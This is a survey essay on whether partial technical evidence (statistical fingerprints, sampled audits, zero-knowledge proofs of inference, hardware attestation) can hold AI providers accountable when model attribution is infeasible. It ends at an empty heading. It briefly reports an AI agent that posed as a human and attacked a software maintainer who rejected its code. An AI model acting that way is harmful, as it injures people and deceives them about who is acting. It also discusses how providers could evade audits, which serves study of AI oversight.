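# Can partial technical guarantees support accountability when full model attribution is infeasible?

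## What accountability asks for and what partial technical evidence offers

Model attribution means establishing which artificial intelligence (AI) model produced a given output, answered a given request or took a given action. Many organisations that use large models send requests to a provider, which runs the model and returns its outputs, so they cannot see the computation. Proving conclusively which model was used is often infeasible, partly because the provider controls the machines and partly because two models can write the same sentence. Engineers can sometimes supply a partial guarantee instead, meaning technical evidence that has a known, non-zero chance of error or covers only some of the events in question. Whether that is enough to hold anyone to account depends on what accountability requires, which scholars of government and designers of cryptographic protocols have defined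 differently.

### A hospital and four questions

Suppose a hospital pays a provider for access to a named model, and its pharmacists use the model to check prescriptions. One answer recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug. A nurse gives that dose, and the patient is harmed. The answer arrived under the model's name, but the provider attaches that name and could have attached it to the output of a cheaper model. Serving a different model from the one promised is called model substitution. No one can tell from the text of the answer whether this happened, since the named model could have made the same mistake.

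"Which model was it?" can stand for at least four questions here.

1. Which model did the provider serve in reply to the pharmacist's request?
2. Which model wrote a text that turns up in the wild, with no record of any request? The hospital might find the same dosing advice on a printed sheet in a ward, and nobody may remember where it came from.
3. From which other model did a developer derive this one? Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, so the error could go back to a parent model that a different firm built.
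4. Which person or firm answers for the harm?

Deciding who must answer for the harm can be a separate question from identifying the model. Kroll, in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, holds that the creators, operators and controllers of a system must all answer for its outcomes. The hospital could therefore know exactly which model wrote the answer and still find the developer, the provider and its own IT department blaming one another. It could also have a contract naming the provider without knowing anything about the model.

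### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed to keep the word for one kind of social relation, in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition also fits the hospital fairly well. The provider is the actor, and the forum could be the hospital itself, a court or a health regulator.

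The word "may" matters in this definition because, for Bovens, the possibility of sanctions separates an account from a non-committal supply of information, even if no sanctions are imposed. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen in many countries, for example, have no formal power to sanction but can still be very effective in securing reparation. Transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it, so a provider that only posts performance statistics on its website has not yet accounted to anybody.

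Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI and attributes much of the difficulty to an asymmetry of information. The forum can often get the details only if the party it is questioning cooperates. The hospital, for example, asks which model answered, the provider replies that it was the one in the contract, and the hospital has no evidence to check that against. Technical evidence matters to accountability mainly because it could let the forum check such answers for itself.

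Holding the provider to account could serve several aims. One is deterrence. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust their policies beforehand. Another is explanation, since the hospital will want to know what happened even if nobody is punished or pays compensation. The patient wants redress. Everyone has an interest in correction, so that the next pharmacist does not get the same answer. Kun regards correction as the real goal, with rewards and punishments as mere tools for steering future conduct. These aims do not all need the same evidence. Redress requires facts about one answer to one pharmacist. Deterrence requires only that the provider expects substitution to be detected often enough to make it not worthwhile, and it hardly matters which answer reveals it.

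### The definition from computer security

Cryptographers needed a definition of accountability for a more specific problem. Protocols for voting, auctions and contract signing rely on notaries and authorities whom the other participants must partly trust, and Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, wanted to measure how well a protocol exposes such parties when they cheat. Their definition has a goal and a judge. The goal is the set of runs of the protocol that count as correct, for instance those in which the published election result matches the votes. The judge is a procedure, often one that any observer can carry out, which takes the available evidence and names parties that misbehaved. The same three researchers restate the definition in *Formal Analysis of Chaumian Mix Nets with Randomized Partial Checking* (2014) as two conditions:

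- *Fairness.* The probability that the judge blames an honest party is negligible.
- *Completeness.* The probability that the goal fails and the judge nevertheless blames no misbehaving party is at most λ, a number between 0 and 1 (plus a negligible amount).

In the hospital's case, the goal would be for the named model to answer all or nearly all requests, and whatever test an auditor runs would determine whether that goal is met.

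The 2010 definition allows a judge to miss violations with probability up to a bound λ, but not to blame the innocent. Setting λ to zero would require the judge to catch every violation, and *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems* (Küsters and Müller, 2017) explains why this is usually too much to ask. Its argument concerns verifiability, a weaker notion in which the judge only accepts or rejects a result. Some voters never check that their ballots appear on the public board, so an authority always has some chance of dropping a vote unnoticed.

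The 2014 paper analyses a case that shows how much failure the definition can accommodate. A mix net is a chain of servers that shuffles encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. In *Making Mix Nets Robust For Electronic Voting*, Jakobsson, Juels and Rivest proposed that each server reveal a randomly selected part of its work instead of proving all of it correct. Küsters and colleagues proved that servers that manipulate more than *k* honest votes escape all blame with probability at most (3/4)^(*k*+1), and that servers that cheat cleverly can reach this bound. Altering a single vote can therefore escape blame three times in four. The probability is under 18 per cent for more than five altered votes and under 4.5 per cent for more than ten. An honest server has at most a negligible risk of being blamed.

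Because of this asymmetry, the definition allows a weak check that catches only one cheat in four, with λ at 3/4, but not a test with a constant chance of accusing the innocent. A forum can decide whether the weak check is good enough. The probability of a false accusation, however, must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the cryptographic keys. A test that wrongly flags one honest provider in a hundred therefore fails on fairness, however many cheats it catches. Tests that compare the statistical behaviour of models tend to have errors of this sort. Repeating the test on fresh outputs helps if its errors are independent, but not if it wrongly flags the same honest provider every time for the same reason.

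Later work is stricter still. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) has no error term, so on every possible run the verdict must name exactly the parties that caused the violation. In one of its examples, a monitor lets doctors open the files of other doctors' patients, since emergencies occur, but it logs each request and acts only on those with a digital signature. Anyone with the log can see who signed each request. The verdict is exact because the signature ties each request to one doctor, whereas no such mark ties the overdose answer to a model unless somebody arranged for one beforehand. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) states the general condition that designers must build the protocol so that parties who deviate from it leave publicly observable evidence of violations.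 It does not require exposing every dishonest party, since a dishonest party may behave just as an honest one would and so leave no evidence.

Proving that someone caused harm takes more than proving that they broke a rule. *Programs as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before take-off and the plane then goes into a dive. The pilot broke the rules, but the plane dived because of a part that maintenance staff had failed to replace. Datta and colleagues note that the penalty for breaking a rule can be far lighter than the penalty for causing deaths. The hospital could face the same problem. If the provider swapped the model but the named model would have recommended the same dose, the provider broke its contract without causing the overdose, at least on the simple test of what would have happened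 otherwise. Even a perfect proof of substitution would therefore leave the patient's claim unresolved.

A verdict also has to name somebody. According to Küsters and Müller, no party faces any real consequence if a judge can conclude only that a voter, the ballot board or all the trustees misbehaved. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) counts a verdict against a group as a weaker level of accountability, which seems right for the hospital. If the evidence shows that either the provider or a reseller between it and the hospital swapped the model, but not which, a contract can make one of them answer for both. Bovens describes how courts similarly hold large public bodies to account for the collective outcome without having to find the official at fault.

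### Error rates in numbers

Outside cryptography, forums act on evidence whose chance of error is small but not negligible. Three quantities describe such evidence. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that a test flags, and power is the share of violations that it flags. Confidence applies to a conclusion about something unknown, such as the share of answers that came from a substitute. A conclusion has 95 per cent confidence if the method that produced it gives a true conclusion at least 95 times in 100.

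Suppose the hospital receives 100,000 answers in a year and an auditor checks 300 of them, chosen at random. The check catches every substitute but wrongly flags one genuine answer in a thousand. If the provider substituted 1 per cent of all answers, the chance that the sample contains no substitute is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. An auditor who accuses the provider after any flag therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of catching substitution on that scale. If all 300 answers pass, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the provider substituted fewer than 1 per cent of the year's answers.

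An honest provider faces a 0.1 per cent risk of a false flag 300 times, so its chance of receiving at least one is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26 per cent. With the same check and sample, the auditor could wait for three flags before accusing anyone. That would lower the false-positive rate to about 0.4 per cent, but it would also reduce power against 1 per cent substitution to about 64 per cent.

The probability that a provider is honest after a clean audit depends on both the audit result and how common substitution is among providers. The audit does not measure how common substitution is, so a clean result at 95 per cent confidence does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the provider is honest.

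### Sources of partial evidence

Five techniques come up repeatedly as sources of evidence. A statistical fingerprint is a pattern in a model's outputs that tends to distinguish it from other models. To use one, an investigator compares the outputs with those of a candidate set, the list of models treated as possible sources. A watermark is a statistical signal that a provider adds to outputs so that others can recognise them later. Sampled verification checks a random subset of computations, for instance by rerunning the declared model on a recorded input, and draws a conclusion about the rest. Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a protected processor about which software it is running. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing anything else about it.

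Fingerprints and watermarks are properties of the text, so an investigator could look for them on the printed sheet in the ward. The other techniques need records or systems on the provider's side, and usually the provider's cooperation.

### One answer or many

The audit of 300 answers gives a guarantee about a rate, an upper limit on the share of the year's answers that could have come from a substitute. The patient's case depends on the single answer that the pharmacist read, and the audit provides almost no guarantee about that. The chance that the auditor's sample included it is 0.3 per cent. A clean result that limits substitution to 1 per cent still leaves room for nearly a thousand substituted answers, and the overdose answer could be one of them.

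Bad audit results cannot be applied directly to a single answer either. If an audit found that the provider had substituted 30 per cent of answers, the probability that the overdose came from a substitute would not necessarily be 30 per cent. The provider might send short questions to the cheap model and long ones to the expensive model, in which case the length of the pharmacist's question would matter more than the average. Evidence about a single event also reveals little about the rate. A zero-knowledge proof for the pharmacist's request could establish which model answered it but would leave the other 99,999 answers as uncertain as before. The mix net also gives different assurance about single events and overall patterns, since it is unlikely to catch one altered vote but likely to catch someone who alters many.

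Deterrence and correction can often rely on rates. A regulator who learns that a provider substituted one answer in twenty can fine it or order it to stop without knowing which answers were substituted. Redress and explanation concern one patient, and a rate gives that patient's lawyer evidence of the provider's general practice but not of what happened in the patient's case. Still, accountability in Bovens's sense starts with an obligation to explain, before any judgement. A suspicious rate could therefore be enough for a court or regulator to demand the provider's records of the request in that case, even where it would be far too weak to justify a penalty for the overdose.

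## Why full model attribution is held to be infeasible

Dosing advice on a printed sheet gives an investigator very little to work with, since it comes with no record of a request and no provider to question. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, argue that identifying the model behind such a text is usually impossible. They focus on disinformation and cyberattacks, whose perpetrators won't cooperate. Their argument has a mathematical part, about what even an unlimited supply of text could reveal, and an empirical part, about how many models exist and how long it would take to check them all.

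### Identification in the limit

The mathematical part uses a definition that E. Mark Gold published in 1967 for language learning. It treats a model as only the set of texts the model can produce. A learner, meaning any procedure for guessing, receives an endless sequence of texts from one model, in any order, with every text the model can produce appearing at least once. After each text, the learner guesses a candidate that could have produced all the texts so far. A class of candidates is *identifiable in the limit* if there is a learner that, for every model in the class and every order of the texts, reaches the right model after finitely many guesses and keeps that guess from then on.

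Whether a learner can eventually identify the model behind a stream of texts depends on what Dana Angluin, in 1980, called tell-tale sets. A candidate is narrower than model A if it can produce some but not all of A's texts, and no others. A tell-tale set for A is a finite collection of A's texts that no narrower candidate could produce in full. Once the learner has seen the whole set, it can safely guess A. If the guess is wrong, the true source can produce some text that A cannot, and that text will eventually appear and reveal the mistake.

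Cebrian and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with models that write only the letter x. The first candidate can write strings of length 1, the second can write strings of length 1 or 2, and so on without end. One more candidate can write strings of any length. Suppose this unlimited candidate is the source. However many strings the learner has seen, the longest has some length *m*, and the candidate that stops at *m* could have produced them all. The unlimited candidate therefore has no tell-tale set. A learner that always guesses the narrowest fit will never settle on an answer, and one that eventually switches to the unlimited candidate will be wrong whenever the source is a limited one.

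Identification can fail when there are infinitely many candidates. According to the paper, the same is true in principle of language models, because someone could fine-tune a model (train it further) to produce exactly the texts in any finite collection. This is an idealisation, since a real fine-tuned model can still write other things, but it is hard to deny that an investigator can always imagine one more model that fits.

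Adding probabilities to an infinite class doesn't help. The learner still sees only which texts appear, not how likely each one was, and plain sets are a special case of probabilistic models. Identification always succeeds when the candidates are a finite collection of plain sets (which the paper calls "deterministic") known in advance. For each candidate narrower than A, one picks a text that A can produce and the narrower candidate cannot, and these texts form a tell-tale set. With finitely many probabilistic models, identification can fail even when there are only two. Attribution is therefore guaranteed to be possible in only one of the four regimes, the finite deterministic one.

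Even in that regime, the learner cannot tell when it has settled on an answer, so the theorem gives no error rate, however many texts the learner has seen. An auditor or a court would want that rate. The theorem also requires candidates to have different sets of possible texts. A language model that samples from its full range of probabilities gives practically every string some small chance, so real models have almost the same set of possible texts and differ mainly in how likely they are to produce each one.

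### The two-model counterexample

The paper's own contribution is the result for two probabilistic models, which is also the result that matters most for real systems. Both models write only strings of x, which can be any length *n* from 1 upwards. The first model gives the string of length *n* a probability of 1/2^*n* multiplied by 3/2 if *n* is even and by 3/4 if *n* is odd. The second uses 1/2 for even *n* and 5/4 for odd *n* instead. The string x therefore has probability 3/8 under the first model and 5/8 under the second, while xx has probability 3/8 and 1/8 respectively.

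If an adversary chooses the order of the texts, it can present x, then xx, then xxx, and so on. Every possible string appears, as Gold's rules require, and the sequence is the same whichever model is the source. The learner must therefore make the same guesses in both cases and be wrong in one of them. More data cannot help, because the models differ only in how often each string occurs, and the adversary has removed that information.

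If the strings are instead random draws from the model, a few dozen are usually enough to tell the two models apart. The baseline probabilities of the even lengths add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, so even-length strings make up 3/2 × 1/3 = 1/2 of the first model's output but only 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of the second's. Suppose an investigator collects 30 strings and names the first model if at least 10 have even length. The investigator will wrongly clear the first model 2.1 per cent of the time when it produced the strings, and wrongly name it 2.0 per cent of the time when the second model did. A single string is much weaker evidence, because the first model is only three times as likely as the second to produce an even-length one.

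Cebrian and colleagues concede that if the samples followed the model's own distribution, one might detect the differences in frequency over time. Yet they overstate the result when they conclude that it is an information-theoretic limit that holds even with infinite data. The theorem shows that attribution fails when someone has removed the frequencies from the evidence, but it does not show that two models with different output frequencies are indistinguishable.

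How much this helps depends on who selects the texts. A propagandist chooses what to publish. In the toy example, one running the first model could discard four out of every five even-length strings, or 40 per cent of the output, and the rest would follow the second model's probabilities exactly. Random sampling is therefore a poor assumption for texts that an attacker has released. It is a better assumption when an auditor sends prompts to a provider and records every reply, as long as the provider cannot recognise the auditor's prompts and treat them differently.

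### How many candidates, and how long to check them

Cebrian and colleagues used a Stanford catalogue that listed 359 language models and 112 datasets in January 2025. They assumed that anyone could fine-tune any openly released model on any one of the datasets. Each closed model therefore counts as one candidate, while each open model counts once as released and once more for each dataset. The total grew from about ten candidates in 2019 to about 10,000 by 2023 and more than 30,000 by 2025, doubling about every six months. If fine-tuning can combine two datasets, the 2025 figure is around a million, and with three it approaches ten million.

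These are hypothetical pairings of models with datasets, and many of them may never have existed. The count doubles so quickly partly because it multiplies two growing lists, which makes it grow faster than either. But it leaves out every model fine-tuned on private data, and nobody knows how many of those there are. The exercise makes it fairly clear that no investigator could draw up a complete list of suspects, though 30,000 is not an estimate of how many there would be in a real investigation.

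The computing estimates are less discouraging than the paper suggests. A natural way to attribute a text is to calculate how probable it would have been under each model. The known models had about 22 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in total. At one arithmetic operation per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), checking a text of 100,000 tokens takes 2.2 × 10^18 operations. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, can do 1.7 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak, so it would need about 1.3 seconds. Checking 10,000 such texts would take 3.6 hours. Checking everything Americans generate with these models in a year, which Cebrian and colleagues put at 4.8 × 10^14 tokens, would take about 200 years.

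Monitoring a whole country by brute force would take 200 years, but investigating the overdose doesn't require it. Real models need several times more computation than these estimates assume, and the 1.3 seconds covers only the catalogued models, not their fine-tuned variants. Still, if all 30,000 variants were of average size, checking one text against them would take less than two minutes by the same optimistic arithmetic.

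The calculation requires the weights of every suspect model and, ideally, the prompt, but an investigator of a single incident often cannot get the weights because many models are closed. If the true source is a private variant missing from the list of suspects, the calculation will still rank the listed models and put one of them first. Even when the list is complete, models may behave too similarly to tell apart. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from quantised copies of themselves, which store the same weights at lower precision and are cheaper to run. Accuracy was between 48 and 52 per cent, no better than chance. Cai and colleagues note that unrelated models are much easier to tell apart. According to *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), earlier research shows that the source is often recoverable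 from text, but that research leaves it less clear how this changes as the candidates become more similar.

Cebrian and colleagues also describe a case in which outsiders identified a likely source. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. Analysts at the security firm Pindrop and at UC Berkeley used artefacts in the audio to trace it to the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. They had no proof, but the trace gave them a company to question. ElevenLabs said it could not comment on specific incidents, which Cebrian and colleagues take as a hint that it could not quickly confirm or deny the match.

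### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

The paper recommends engineering traceability in advance instead of inferring it afterwards. For a hospital that buys answers from a provider, the most complete method would be to attach a cryptographic proof to every reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights. With each reply, it sends a proof that running those weights on the prompt produces that text. Anyone who has the commitment, prompt and reply can check the proof, and if it is a zero-knowledge proof, they learn nothing else about the weights. A provider that ran a cheaper model would have a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. Unlike a fingerprint, the proof works equally well when two models write alike, because it depends on the computation, not the writing style.

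Until recently such proofs were far too slow to be practical for large models. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. At FlashProve's rate, that would take about nine seconds. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented another fast system in the same month. The table combines Solberg's figures for Sable with the FlashProve figures in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

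| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one graphics processor | about 110 tokens a second | about 44 tokens a second |
| Cost relative to ordinary computation | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
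| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

The overhead ratios have different baselines, but they still give a fair idea of the scale. FlashProve's baseline is vLLM, a widely used serving program, whereas Sable's is Solberg's own software. A provider that wanted to prove every reply would need dozens of times as many graphics processors as it uses to produce the replies, which explains why none does so routinely. Results this good also require purpose-built software. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a prover called DeepProve took 104 seconds on ordinary processors for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards.

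For one customer, however, the bill may be modest. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proofs for all of the hospital's 100,000 answers in a year would cost about $6,400 if every request were that long. Proving only a random sample of requests would cost less, but it would again give up completeness. For a customer who wants proofs, the changes the provider would have to make are a larger difficulty than the cost.

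A proof needs an exact function, but ordinary servers don't compute one because they use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. If this changes one token, everything after it can change too. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a version that uses only integers, which differs noticeably from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the ordinary model at 86.3 per cent of positions, though the versions of two newer models came within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that FlashProve's developers scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference and none matched the integer model's top choice at every token.

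A forum that demanded exact proofs from an ordinary service would therefore constantly accuse honest providers, which the cryptographic definition of accountability does not allow. Either the provider must switch its customers to the integer model, or the test must become more lenient. FlashProve offers a policy that accepts tokens other than the top choice. This makes it more compatible with real services, but a reply from a closely related model might then pass too, so overlapping behaviour becomes a problem again. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the integer model by proving facts about the floating-point computation itself, within a tolerance for rounding. To limit the computation needed, the system checks only a random sample, so it too gives a partial guarantee.

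Several other things remain unproved even when a proof passes:

- *The rest of the reply.* Under its default policy FlashProve checks a single token, the one that follows a window of at most 1,024. It doesn't check random sampling, which most services use to vary their wording, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including sampling and the point at which it stops.
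- *The name of the model.* The proof ties the reply to a commitment, and somebody still has to tie the commitment to the model in the contract. With open weights anyone can recompute it. With closed weights the customer learns that the provider used the same model as before, but not that this model deserves its name.
- *The model's history.* A proof of inference takes the weights as given and doesn't show which parent model they came from. Proof of training is a separate problem, and the system in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is one attempt at it.
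- *The software.* Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The team does not promise that the research paper, the Lean version and the program that actually runs all describe the same system, according to Help Net Security.

Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. They would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so Solberg intends Sable for models whose weights are already public. The hospital's provider would need to offer the integer version of such a model and agree to run the prover. Anthropic describes FlashProve's code as an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plan to use it in its commercial services.

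### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation requires far less computation. The provider runs the model inside a protected area of the processor, which the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When the software starts, the processor computes a hash of it, a short value that changes if the software changes, and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the expected software and weights. The reply must also travel over a connection that ends inside the protected area, or the provider could attest one machine and answer from another.

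Speed is no longer much of an objection to attestation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of 1 to 3 per cent on NVIDIA's B200 processors with a well-configured system, and 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests a commercial interest in the result. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays 21 to 30 per cent longer on an older chip. Even the largest of these figures is tiny compared with the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof, and attestation works with ordinary floating-point models.

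Cai and colleagues describe attestation as moving trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware manufacturer. If an attacker extracts a signing key or finds a flaw in the chip's firmware, the signature proves nothing. Attestation also depends on the type of chip. Song points out that schemes built on confidential-computing graphics processors do not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, so a provider that uses those chips could not adopt the schemes as they stand.

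The customer gets evidence about which software the machine loaded, not a mathematical check of the calculation behind each answer. That evidence is only as informative as the reference hash. If the provider publishes neither its serving software nor a hash of its weights, the customer can verify the signature but can't tell what software or model the signed hash represents. AI agents also use tools such as web browsers and databases. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) notes that an agent on attested hardware can still acquire new tools unnoticed, and that attestation doesn't supply the tamper-evident records that investigators would need after an incident.

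Both methods depend on the party under suspicion. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of hosted-model security, 50 of which proposed defences, and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider on their own. Someone who runs an openly available model to produce propaganda has no reason to attach a proof, so neither method helps much with attributing text found in circulation. If the machine that sent the overdose answer produced no attestation that day, nobody can create one afterwards. The provider could try to construct a proof later from a stored prompt and reply, but if ordinary floating-point software generated the reply, an exact proof would probably fail even for the right model.

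## Three views on whether partial evidence is enough

If the hospital's provider offers neither proofs nor attestation, the hospital has to rely on statistical evidence, such as fingerprints and checks of a few answers. Researchers disagree about whether such evidence is enough for accountability. Some think it is enough if it creates a credible chance of being caught. Others hold that a definite person or organisation must answer for what happened, and that a probable match doesn't establish who that is. A third group thinks it depends on how the evidence is used, so a weak match could justify asking questions but not imposing a fine.

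### A credible chance of being caught

Computer security has mostly relied on prevention, requiring people to prove they have permission before doing anything sensitive. In 2011, Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues argued in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* that prevention alone is inadequate and that security also needs ways to deal with violations afterwards. One of their examples is emergency access to another doctor's patient files. Künnemann and colleagues later also handled this case by logging requests instead of blocking them. Banks similarly don't check the signatures on many small cheques unless a dispute arises.

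Feigenbaum and her co-authors deliberately use a weak definition of accountability. An entity is accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, there is some positive probability that it is, or could be, punished. Nobody has to identify the violator, or even know that a violation took place. This definition leaves out the obligation to explain oneself, which is where accountability starts for Bovens. Feigenbaum and her co-authors acknowledge that their emphasis on sanctions is open to dispute. They cite the political scientist Richard Mulgan, who thought that sanctions may go beyond "giving an account", but also that calling someone to account seems incomplete if nobody puts anything right. They also consider whether "deterrence" would be a better word.

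Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011), in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, define punishment as leaving the violator worse off, either on average or in the typical case, than if there had been no violation. Losses unrelated to the violation don't count. Their example of punishment without identification is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the policy is that people should bid exactly what the item is worth to them. Someone who values a painting at £100 but bids £120 will have to pay £110 if that is the next bid, and so loses £10. If they bid only £80, they will lose the painting to a bid of £90, and with it the chance to make £10. Misstating the value never helps the bidder and sometimes hurts them, so the rules penalise it automatically, even though only the bidder knows what the painting is worth to them.

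Applied to model providers, the case runs as follows.

1. The purpose of accountability is to change what providers do.
2. A provider that considers breaking a rule responds to what it expects to lose, which depends on the chance of a penalty as well as its size.
3. A test can create a substantial chance of a penalty without catching every violation, and sometimes without anyone establishing who committed it.
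4. Partial evidence can therefore be enough for accountability.

The third premise is more plausible for some mechanisms than for others. The auction's rules ensure that the loss falls on the right person. A hospital could imitate this by tying part of the provider's fee to its accuracy on questions with known answers. A provider that switched to a worse model would then tend to lose money even if nobody discovered the switch. With a fingerprint test, however, the penalty falls on whichever provider the test flags, and the test can be wrong.

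The definition from Feigenbaum and colleagues sets no limit on how often honest parties are punished. Küsters and colleagues required that a judge almost never blame an honest party, but Feigenbaum and colleagues require only that violators do worse than if they had complied. A test that got 60 per cent of cheats and 30 per cent of honest providers fined would meet that requirement if the fine were large enough. The "positive probability" of punishment can also be tiny. A provider with a one-in-a-million chance of being fined for cheating counts as accountable, although it would probably cheat anyway. The 2011 papers suggest that occasional punishment might deter violations, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

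Bańka and Chudziak (2026) offer more recent support in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, concluding that discipline "need not arise from perfect detection". They used two AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to simulate a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposes a trade and can attach a few checkable claims, for instance that the trade is a hedge or that its risk is within the limit. The risk manager audits some of these claims against the facts and decides whether to approve the trade. The trader gains if it gets a bad trade approved and is penalized if an audit exposes a false claim.

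Attaching claims raised the risk manager's approval rate for borderline trades that were within the limits from at most about 9 per cent to over 96 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of the trades it approved broke the limits, however often it audited. This was true even when it never audited, so fear of audits can hardly explain why so few did.

The tests with higher temptation raise the same doubt. The risk manager audited 30 per cent of proposals in these tests, so it could catch a false claim at most 30 per cent of the time. Bańka and Chudziak's formula puts the detection rate needed for deterrence at a third or more in the ordinary setting and two thirds or more in the tempting one, if honest and false claims take the same effort to write. Bad trades still made up only 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of approvals. The simulation also assumed that every audit reveals the unambiguous truth, and Bańka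 and Chudziak leave fallible audits to future work. Fingerprint tests make mistakes, so the simulation is weak evidence that they would deter anyone.

It better supports putting the burden on the party that has the information. The risk manager rejected borderline trades by default if they came without checkable claims, so the trader stood to lose trades by staying silent. A hospital could similarly refuse to pay for answers unless the provider keeps a record of how it produced them.

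### A definite party to answer

Deterrence does little for the patient who received the overdose. A patient who wants compensation needs someone to sue. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) starts from this need and compares four ways of making AI agents accountable. An operator or the public can watch what agents do, agents can build up public reputations, engineers can restrict what agents can do, or a legal process can trace a harmful act to whoever is legally responsible for the agent. He, Shan and colleagues think all four are useful but only the last has legal force, a view they call the ex-post attribution thesis.

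1. Some acts of AI agents, such as fraud, breach of contract and negligent injury, have legal consequences, and their victims need a remedy.
2. A legal remedy requires a person or organisation against whom a court can order it.
3. Observation may reveal everything about an act except who is responsible for it. A damaged reputation doesn't compensate anybody, and no restriction prevents every harm.
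4. Accountability for such acts therefore requires a reliable path, open only through due process, from the act to a definite legal person.

They use "definite" to mean a specific party rather than a probabilistic match, so a fingerprint that made one firm the likely source of an answer would not be enough.

The thesis is argued rather than proved, and it covers only acts with legal consequences. Where something else matters more, such as informing customers or preventing harm, He and colleagues don't want attribution to displace the other approaches. They also have an interest in the subject, since their paper describes a Chinese national system for giving AI agents traceable identities and three of the four work for bodies that run parts of it. The paper was written before the system's public launch and contains no measurements of it in use.

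*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source software project for rejecting its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, under an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person behind it. Drawing on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, Nguyen and colleagues listed 20 conditions that can make accountability unachievable, and found 17 of them in this case. They argue more generally that accountability has "nothing to attach to" without an actor who can fill the role in Bovens's definition. Identifying the model behind the OpenClaw agent would not have supplied such an actor.

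The path that He and colleagues require has two links, from the act to the agent and from the agent to its legal principal, the person or organisation responsible for it. The agent signs its actions with a cryptographic key, which a legal authority can trace to the principal. An agent running any model could hold the same key, so the thesis requires certainty about who is responsible but no knowledge of which model was involved.

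This matters for the hospital, whose contract already names a definite party, the provider. The hospital doesn't know whether the provider kept its promise, and the thesis sets no standard of proof for that question. Civil courts regularly decide such questions on evidence that leaves some doubt. Someone could consistently hold that a fingerprint is never enough to pick a defendant from a list of suspects but still accept one as evidence of what a known defendant did.

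The Chinese system is also partial, because it covers only the actions that leave a verified record of which agent acted, which He and colleagues call the accountability surface. A designer can require a record once per session, for every call to a service, for every message or not at all. More records make it easier to attribute actions, but also to link an agent's activities together. In the system as built, services that require accountability check every call, and others may accept calls with no record. Registration is voluntary. Subordinate agents that share a key are indistinguishable, so the record may point only to a group of agents. The registered principal could also be a front for the person actually responsible, in which case the attribution would be definite but wrong.

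The second view therefore rules out only one kind of partial guarantee, a test that identifies the likely culprit with a known chance of error. It is compatible with a system that records only some actions, provided each record can be traced to a definite party.

### What the Accountability Horizon theorem proves

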